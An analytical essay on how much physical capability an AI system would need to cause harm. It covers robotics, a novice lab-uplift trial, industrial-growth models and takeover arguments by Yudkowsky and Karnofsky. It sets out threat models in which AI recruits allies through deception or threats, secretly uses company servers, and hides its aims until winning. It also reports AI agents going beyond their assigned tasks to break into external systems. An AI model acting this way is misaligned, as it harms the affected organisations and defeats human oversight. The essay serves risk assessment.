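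Industrial robot arms are becoming more versatile. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, factories can now often give a robot a different job by changing its code, whereas older robots were built for one activity. An AI system with access to a newer robot can therefore do more than it could with an older one. The owner normally has to grant that access, although AI agents have sometimes got into other people's computer systems without permission.

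### Tacit knowledge

Much physical work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student in neuroscience at Harvard, has implanted tiny lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) describes how she struggled to teach an undergraduate to find the right spot. The landmark is the place where two seams of the skull meet, but it differs from mouse to mouse, and she says that "sometimes you just see it."

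Her skill includes recognising the right spot by eye and placing the lens there without harming the animal. An AI model trained on enough recordings of operations might learn to recognise the spot and tell a student to move slightly left, but the student would still need to practise the hand movements. How much AI helps a beginner therefore depends on whether the beginner lacks information, judgement or manual control, and written tests of AI models measure only the first two.

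### A laboratory trial with novices

The best measurement of AI's help with unfamiliar physical work comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence.

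On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Getting further is useful to someone with more than eight weeks, though it doesn't guarantee that they will finish.

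After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28 percent could do it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52 percent.

Gains on separate tasks may not multiply. The model's estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32 times the likelihood of success, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the three tasks were independent and each were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed.

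The trial rules out a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did. METR (2026) reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

But the trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

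It is also unclear how much a lack of manual skill held participants back. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The AI group did worse than the internet group on only one task, which required analysing DNA sequences, and the models often got the sequences wrong. Better models could remove that obstacle without any improvement in manual skill. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys movements better than text.

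The work was easier in some ways than it would be outside the trial, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they couldn't ask another person for help or study between sessions, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. METR warns that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in real use. The trial didn't test experts or teams.

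By early October 2026, no comparable published trial had used models released that year, so the result is a baseline from 2025 and doesn't set a limit on what current models can teach. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, because AI companies released four leading models while this one was under way. This trial cost $1.9 million, but METR thinks finding people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

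### Robots and irregular work

Robots could make human manual work unnecessary, but in 2026 they are still poor at tasks that vary from one attempt to the next. A traditional industrial robot repeats a fixed series of movements and fails if a cap sticks or a tube is out of place. Robot-run laboratories avoid this problem partly by keeping the layout and the steps the same.

That approach is expensive to extend. Nautilus reports that laboratories use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and that companies have automated only a few hundred of them. An automated centrifuge costs about $80,000, compared with about $2,000 for an ordinary one. The company Medra AI is therefore developing robots that can use ordinary instruments and learn from a scientist's corrections.

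Michelle Lee, who runs Medra, expects robots to match human dexterity in five to ten years. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that "We're not even close". Nathan Lepora of the University of Bristol adds that building a humanoid doesn't solve the problem, because laboratory work requires good hands but not legs. Lee has a company to promote, but she and Goldberg could both be right if progress is rapid over the next few years.

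Binder argues that machines already have good enough bodies and lack only good control. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. People with split-hook artificial hands, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. AI systems can control robots with simple grippers to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

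These examples show that good control can make up for a crude hand in many jobs, though not necessarily in all, since people choose jobs that suit their equipment and someone with a hook still has the rest of a human body. The beach-ball trial supports Binder for a simple task. Positioning a live mouse is much harder, and I know of no robot that does it as well as Chahyadinata.

### Machines that build machines

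If AI systems could control robots as skilfully as people use their hands, robots could build more robots, along with the factories, power stations and chips they need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that might follow. Today a shortage of workers limits such growth, because new factories need staff and workers, unlike robots, can't be manufactured.

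Binder sets out the argument in roughly four steps:

1. An AI system able to do every kind of remote work could also control robots.
2. Robots and the chips to run them would be cheap compared with wages.
3. An economy with such robots could produce everything it needs to expand, including its workforce.
4. It could therefore keep reinvesting its output and grow as fast as it can copy itself.

Goldberg's doubts about dexterity apply mainly to the first step, and Binder himself says that current AI is not close to the ability he assumes. For the second step, he argues that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, and assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. At a quarter of the speed, it would still pay for itself in about six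 months.

Binder estimates the speed of growth from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy using the same production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the doubling time of today's economy at about fifteen years. Binder attributes the gap mainly to today's low reinvestment. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

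The calculation takes each industry's mix of inputs from the tables and lets the machines supply all of them, so it doesn't assume that thinking can replace steel or electricity. Because the stock of machines grows, the calculation avoids intelligence saturation, in which more thinking adds nothing when the stock is fixed.

A simplified model shows what sets the doubling time. Suppose machines in use could make new equipment each year worth a fraction r of their own value. If their owners reinvest a share s of the output and new equipment takes L years to start work, the growth rate g satisfies

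g = s × r × e^(−gL)

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.69 ÷ g. The formula includes an exponential because today's additions come from the stock that existed L years ago, which was smaller. The table assumes r = 0.69 and ignores wear.

| Delay before new equipment works | Doubling time if owners reinvest everything | If they reinvest half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
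| 2 years | 2 years | 3.1 years |

Binder's more detailed model gives broadly similar figures. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years, and with half of output reinvested it is 20 months. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of the total. Faster construction would help much more.

These rates apply once the machines exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after suitable AI arrives, and another two years to double again. For the early phase, Denain and Rivière estimate that, under ordinary human managers and with unlimited money, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car factory takes six to ten months.

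The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The gears are easier to make than computer chips, so production could expand. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

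A robot working around the clock could replace about four people on 40-hour weeks, so ten million robots could do the work of about 40 million people. That would transform some industries, but billions of people do physical work. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. He assumes that AI runs the expansion and that investors divert resources from the rest of the economy. Denain and Rivière, by contrast, mostly leave out robots building robots.

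Some historical evidence supports fast growth, but there is no close parallel. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, despite huge government funding. People did the work in both cases, and production of military vehicles fell sharply after the war.

One objection is that some tasks will resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This works only if the freed workers have the right skills and can get to where the work is. If the remaining task takes years to learn, growth would slow much earlier.

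Raw materials seem less likely to stop the expansion soon. Binder thinks mining could become much more expensive without slowing growth much, because it is only about 1 percent of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Laws could also slow the expansion, though Binder expects some country to permit it for the profits and military power.

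Whether technological progress needs such an expansion depends on how well thinking can replace physical inputs in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, if laboratories and equipment stayed fixed, cognitive effort would have to rise by a further factor of about 3.7 to speed up progress tenfold. That is a small obstacle if AI effort grows many thousandfold. But they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking. With the same weight and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only to about 3.3 times its starting level, so a tenfold speed-up would require more physical inputs too.

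MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it will be worth using abundant thinking to get more from each experiment, and that companies will build more equipment. Both would raise the ceiling, but building equipment takes time, so the forecast of a very fast start still depends heavily on the elasticity.

### Minimums that remain

Physical work requires a minimum amount of energy, however it is done. Lifting 1,000 litres of water by 50 metres takes at least 0.14 kilowatt-hours. A pump that is 60 percent efficient uses about 0.23, so even a perfect design could save only 40 percent. Finding water closer to the surface might save more, but lifting it would still take energy.

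Physical work also requires a minimum amount of material. Better engineering can make a pump housing lighter or replace its steel with plastic, but some material still has to withstand the pressure. Recycling provides material only if somebody has collected and sorted it.

Instructions cross the world in a fraction of a second, but a container ship takes about a month to carry parts from China to northern Europe. An aircraft takes less than a day but burns far more fuel per tonne. Making the parts locally avoids most of the journey, but only if the right machine and material are already there.

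Growth also takes time. Going from 16,000 humanoid robots a year to a billion takes about 16 doublings, or 16 years if production doubles every year. Baker's yeast can double in about 90 minutes under good conditions, so with enough sugar and a large enough tank, a gram can grow to a tonne in about 20 doublings, or 30 hours, and a kilogram can do so in about 15 hours.

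## How much physical capability an AI system needs to cause harm

Shipping a tonne of parts across an ocean takes the same minimum energy no matter who sends them, but the sender doesn't have to own the ship. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky both conclude that an AI system that owns almost nothing could do enormous harm by using other people's ships, factories and labour.

*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the bolder claim that an intelligent enough system could work its way up to overwhelming power from any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". He thinks an internet connection would be enough, and that the ability to write text that people read probably would be too. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, assumes only that AI systems are about as capable as people and enormously numerous.

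Their shared argument has three premises:

1. The world already contains the machines, the hazards and the willing or deceivable people that a harmful plan would need.
2. An AI system can reach many of them over a network.
3. With enough intelligence, it can get them used for its own purpose before anyone stops it.

If all three hold, the system needs almost no physical capability of its own at first. Causing the harm still takes machines, materials and labour, but people supply them.

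Yudkowsky bases the third premise on the quality of thought, and Karnofsky bases it on the number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Both assumptions come from a forecasting model for AI that arrives around 2036, not from measurements of real systems. The estimate also doesn't account for how long the copies would have to wait for somebody to build or deliver something.

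### Machines and people that already exist

History supports the first premise up to a certain scale. People have fought world wars and committed genocides, so the world evidently contains enough equipment and willing people for harm of that size. It is a conjecture that it also contains enough for something nobody has managed, such as permanent control of the whole world.

One objection is that owners guard the most dangerous things most closely. They lock them up, vet the people who work with them and often require two people to approve their use. An AI system planning to cause harm therefore can't assume it could use a machine just because the machine exists.

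Defenders of the argument can reply that a planner needs only one route and can choose one that avoids the guards. Cold Takes lists several ways to recruit human allies, including deception, threats and honest promises that the AI systems will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better. Allies could rent property in their own names, which would give the authorities little reason to look inside. This is plausible for routes that need only an office, some servers and ordinary workers, but much less so for routes that need one of the few people with access to a guarded site, because those people are hard to replace if they refuse.

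### Reaching something and controlling it

A message can reach billions of people and a huge number of connected devices. But most people ignore strange messages, a connected device does only what its hardware allows, and operators keep some dangerous equipment off the internet.

An AI system that can't access a machine may still be able to contact the people who work with it and try to persuade them to use it on the system's behalf. In experiments, AI models have been more persuasive than experts, though the requests were small and the effects faded within months.

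Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about AI systems without bodies. The comparison works well for earning money, finding allies and breaking into computers, but less well for building things, because the distant people would have to rely on workers on Earth.

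### Intelligence and omnipotence

Critics say the third premise mistakes intelligence for omnipotence. Kelly's attack on thinkism is one version of this criticism. Another concerns the word "sufficiently" in Yudkowsky's claim about systems with "sufficiently high cognitive powers". If it means high enough to succeed, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to think anyone will build such a system. The claim is informative only if it is about a level of intelligence that a real system could reach.

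Yudkowsky's MIRI essay cites AlphaZero as evidence that AI can go far beyond people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go is an ideal case for thinking without experiments, because a computer can play out whole games exactly, millions of times, at almost no cost. There is no such simulator for a plan that relies on hired workers and untried machinery.

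If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How smart could a superintelligence get?* replies instead that an AI system wouldn't need to be omnipotent. Groups of people have often turned fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance over others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. The conquistadors are a mixed example. They defeated much larger populations with a great deal of help from local allies, as Karnofsky expects AI systems to do, but they also had considerable physical capability of their own. They arrived with ships, steel and horses, and the diseases they carried killed a large part of the population.

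Chaos also limits what a planner can do, though mainly when a plan depends on a long chain of exact events and can't be corrected along the way.

The words "before anyone stops it" are the hardest part of the premise to defend. Yudkowsky expects a hostile system to show no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain of winning. But near-certainty about a physical plan normally takes testing, and physical tests leave traces such as purchases, deliveries and failures. A system would struggle to prepare well and stay hidden unless it could replace most of the tests with reasoning. Yudkowsky argues similarly about drastic tasks that people might want an AI system to carry out. He says the system wouldn't get "1000 failed tries" at them because people would notice, and the same reasoning applies to a hostile system.

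Karnofsky considers whether people could unplug the servers. He expects AI systems to look for computers that nobody would shut down. They could have allies rent these computers, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. He grants that there might be warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

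Defenders would also have AI systems. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if AI systems everywhere coordinate against people, which he assumes for the sake of argument. If the defenders' systems stay loyal, most of those hundreds of millions of copies would work for the defence. His case is convincing about a coordinated population of AI systems but much weaker about one hostile system among many loyal ones. He does think a single system could be dangerous in a world that had deliberately built very few. It could break into enough computers to copy itself, earn money and rent more computers, with little competition from other AI systems.

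### Four kinds of harm

Whether the argument succeeds depends on the harm, because different harms need very different amounts of physical work.

| Harm | Physical work it needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital harm, such as stealing or deleting records | Keeping computers and networks running | The owners, who do it anyway |
| Harm through other people, such as fraud or help with a crime | Whatever those people do | The people, with their own hands and equipment |
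| Physical destruction | Using particular machines and materials, and getting into particular places | Hired, deceived or willing people, or machines that the system controls |
| Lasting control | Supplying power, chips and repairs for as long as control lasts | Obedient people at first, and robots if control has to last without human help |

### Digital harm in 2026

On 15 October 2026 India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, announced that AI agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations while AI developers were using the agents for research and evaluation. *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, in The Indian Express, reports that the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal and confidential material. None of the organisations noticed. CERT-In learned of the cases from the AI companies and did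 not name the companies or the victims.

There had been similar cases earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website, and that OpenAI's models breached a start-up during testing. The start-up was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated the breach, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic has disclosed at least four instances of AI models hacking external systems.

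Criminals have also used AI deliberately. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign that the security firm GreyNoise reported in September. The attacker compromised at least 440 installations of one program, belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker gained administrator control of the network seven minutes after getting in. A firewall blocked an attempt elsewhere, and the attacker didn't gain administrator control at most of the identified victims.

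The weaknesses in the Indian cases were ordinary. In *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, Aryan reports CERT-In's view that AI found and exploited them faster, more thoroughly and at greater scale than human attackers. In a separate criminal campaign against Indian companies, the time an attack took to do its damage fell from a few days to a few hours.

These incidents confirm the second premise when the target is data. The agents did not need to act physically, because the computers' owners kept the machines running. A lack of physical capability therefore does almost nothing to prevent digital harm.

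The incidents show less about how severe such harm could become. Reading confidential records is a serious breach, but it is much less severe than disabling a country's services. The cases also don't show how often AI agents succeed, because victims may have missed other intrusions and companies have little reason to announce failed ones. Digital harm can become physical when software controls equipment, or when people depend on records, as they do in a hospital. But entering an office network doesn't show that an agent can operate machinery.

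### Harm through other people

An AI system can cause harm through people by recruiting them for its own plan or by helping them with theirs. Either way, their skill and equipment limit what they can do. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that good instructions may not be enough for a beginner. Someone with a trained team and a workshop may need only the advice they are missing.

Recruiting more people also makes a plan harder to keep secret. Suppose each helper independently has a 2 percent chance of alerting the authorities. A plan with five helpers has a 90 percent chance of staying secret, and one with 50 helpers has a 36 percent chance. With 500 helpers, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

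Helpers who don't know what their work is for are less likely to report it, but they are also less likely to notice when something has gone wrong, which makes the plan less reliable. A planner who relies on them has to foresee more of the problems, and many problems in physical work are hard to foresee.

### Destruction and its scale

For physical destruction, the scale of the harm matters as much as the kind. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues studied whether an AI system could cause human extinction if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's account of the project in Scientific American, concludes that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. The team judged that one of the three well-known dangers it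 examined would most likely leave survivors, and that the other two could in principle cause extinction, but only through deliberate and immensely difficult effort.

According to Vermeer, the system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
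- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing. In its report on the study, The Sociable notes that the system would need human help or generally capable robots to act physically.

The last item on Vermeer's list is necessary because extinction would require further action after society had begun to collapse. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the Earth.

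This finding offers little reassurance about smaller catastrophes, which the study deliberately excluded. A disaster that killed half of humanity wouldn't meet the study's definition, but it might need far less follow-up, and the AI system might not have to survive it.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, draws attention to what could happen after people lose control. In the discussion below it, a defender of the reply argues that an AI system with lasting control could take as long as it liked to carry out any plan. Vermeer's practical obstacles would then matter much less, but the system would first have to overcome the difficulty of gaining control and keeping it.

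### Lasting control and self-sufficiency

In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a test of whether AI systems still need people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died.

Such a population would have to repair its power supply and data centers. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build new power sources. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* adds machine tools, robot parts, roads and bridges to these requirements.

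No AI system is close to being able to maintain the hardware and power supply it runs on without humans. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI points out that few if any robots can fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. AI Impacts estimates that the graphics chips that run AI models last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. AI Impacts concludes that a system that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too.

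The system could first learn every part of the supply chain, but AI Impacts replies that people could much more easily detect an AI system practising chip-making than one lying about its aims. The system could also force or persuade the experts to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people worldwide. Neither reply applies to a system that doesn't care about its own survival, and AI Impacts acknowledges that murder-suicide happens among humans.

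A reader complained that the AI Impacts article overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never considers the problem from the AI's point of view. The complaint is fair, since a system might ration its chips, salvage spare ones or reduce the computing power it needs. These measures could keep it running for years, perhaps long enough to learn some of the missing skills, but they can't replace a supply chain indefinitely.

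In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that reliable machines take a long time to develop and spread. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots that worked well on pavements, but they still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable ones. Even a dexterous robot would be little use if its elbow motor wore out every week, whereas a human body can work for decades.

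Cotra agrees with Binder that robots are limited more by poor control than by poor bodies, and that better AI could improve control quickly. But Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even with the best possible training, today's robots couldn't do everything that people can, partly because their hands are often surprisingly weak. Cotra also thinks very intelligent systems might invent a manufacturing technology that needs no humanoid robots. She finds it hard to be confident that this is unlikely, while Lee thinks it could take decades.

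They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more general systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first reply is persuasive for the most valuable steps in chip-making, but less so for the thousands of ordinary components that the factories also need, for which she relies on general-purpose robots.

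### How many people an AI system needs

An AI system would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but it could control humanity while still depending on human labor. Rulers have always depended on people who grow their food. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. She and Lee discuss a society in which an AI system directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts people would put up with it.

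How many people an AI population needs is therefore more informative than whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that it would need tens of millions today. If it needed that many, a general refusal to work would be a powerful defence, provided people recognised the danger in time and acted together. If it needed only a few thousand, it could rely on coerced people or willing defectors.

Reducing the number of people needed from tens of millions to thousands would require automating nearly all of their work. If 50 million people are needed now, automating 99 percent of their work would still leave 500,000, and getting down to 5,000 would require automating 99.99 percent. Lee considers this last part especially hard because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, someone has to be at that mine.

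### Estimating what a particular harm requires

Forecasters can make better estimates by starting with a specific outcome. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends estimating how long an AI system would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need, and complains that almost nobody does this. The same approach works for harm:

1. Fix the harm and its scale, such as the number of people affected and how long the effects last.
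2. List the possible routes in general terms.
3. Divide each route into steps, and mark each step as mainly thinking, existing data, testing or physical work.
4. For each physical step, ask who could supply it: the system's own machines, machines it can reach over a network, or people it could hire, persuade or deceive.
5. Judge the harm by the route that demands the least of what the system lacks, not by the average route.
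6. Allow for detection and defence, and for the number of attempts the system could make.

The fifth item has a large effect. Suppose three routes have success rates of 6, 1 and 0.1 percent. The average is about 2.4 percent, but an attacker who knows the rates will choose the first route. If defenders close it, the attacker's chance falls to 1 percent. If the second route's rate were 5 percent, closing the first would lower the attacker's chance only from 6 to 5 percent.

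A very intelligent system might find a route to harm that no forecaster has thought of, so an estimate of risk based on known routes may be too low. But a forecaster who assumes that an unknown easy route exists has assumed, without evidence, that the system needs little physical capability to cause harm.

### Ten steps and twenty attempts

Suppose the least demanding route has ten steps, all of which must succeed. Six are thinking steps with a 70 percent chance each, and four are physical steps with a 50 percent chance each. The chance of success is

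0.7^6 × 0.5^4 ≈ 0.0074, or about 0.7 percent

Perfect thinking raises the first factor to 1 and the overall chance to 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent. Better thinking can't raise it any further. The chances multiply as they do in the O-ring function, but the steps here are less likely to succeed.

Physical work is a weaker safeguard when the system can try repeatedly. If it can make twenty independent attempts without being detected, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)^20, or about 72 percent. Without the improvement in thinking, that chance would be about 14 percent.

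Changing the assumptions changes these results a great deal.

| Assumption | Thinking steps at 70% | Perfect thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.7% | 6.25% |
| Twenty independent, undetected attempts | 14% | 72% |
| Twenty attempts, but each failure has a 20% chance of exposing and ending the plan | 3.5% | 25% |
| Twenty undetected attempts, but one physical step either always works or never does | 13% | 47% |
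| Twenty undetected attempts, but each physical step either always works or never does | 5.7% | 6.25% |

In the last two rows, 50 percent means the forecaster doesn't know whether a step can work at all. Repeating such a step doesn't improve the odds, as with laboratory tests that share a flaw. Forecasters who give a step a 50 percent chance should therefore say whether they doubt it can work at all or expect luck to vary from one attempt to the next.

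A 20 percent risk of exposure after each failure also cuts a perfect thinker's chance of success from 72 to 25 percent. Removing the limit on attempts would then raise that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because a plan that had not succeeded within the limit would almost certainly have been exposed already.

Twenty attempts also require people and equipment. If an attempt stops at the first failed physical step, a perfect thinker tries an average of 1.9 physical steps per attempt, or about 38 over twenty attempts. The chance of at least one success therefore rises from 6.25 to 72 percent because of more physical input, not better thinking. For a system that has the resources for only one attempt, the chance stays at 6.25 percent.

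The example also assumes that better thinking leaves the physical steps unchanged, which probably underestimates what intelligence can do. A better planner might choose easier steps, find more skilled helpers or give clearer instructions. If that raised each physical step's chance of success from 50 to 70 percent, a perfect thinker would succeed 24 percent of the time with one attempt. Being able to repeat each failed step once, without starting again, would have a larger effect. At 50 percent per try, each step would then succeed 75 percent of the time and the whole route 32 percent.

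Thinking steps are usually easier to repeat than physical ones, so a system that can recognise its own mistakes may think almost perfectly even if each attempt is mediocre.

### What developers' tests measure

AI companies assess how much their models could help someone cause severe harm. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the models' abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

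The ten-step example shows why the words "well-resourced" matter. Suppose one group has a 95 percent chance of success at each of the four physical steps and another has 10 percent, while both have a 70 percent chance at each of the six thinking steps. An AI model that raises the chance at every thinking step to 100 percent multiplies both groups' overall chances by 8.5. But only the first group becomes much more dangerous, because its overall chance rises from about 10 percent to 81 percent, while the second group's rises from about 0.001 percent to 0.01 percent.

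Written tests of knowledge measure neither manual skill nor whether somebody could obtain the equipment, notice that a step has failed, or connect several steps without attracting attention. A model with full marks on them may therefore be of little help to a group that can't do these things. The 2025 trial with novices tested manual work directly, but not the difficulty of getting equipment and materials.

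Knowledge tests can also make a model look safer than it is, even when they allow more than one attempt. Written questions don't measure whether a model can spot a mistake in a photograph that the user sends, or find a skilled helper for a user who lacks the necessary skill.

A test of digital harm can include almost every step, because a realistic network can stand in for the target. The results should therefore be a better guide to real attacks. In the Indian cases, agents reached live systems during research and evaluation, which shows that such a test can itself cause harm if the agents can leave it.

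Assessors also have to decide who counts as well-resourced. The phrase suggests a group of people with money, staff and a laboratory. An AI system acting on its own starts with none of these, so advice that would help such a group may be useless to it. But the system would also count as well-resourced if it obtained money, accounts in other people's names and a few dozen skilled workers.
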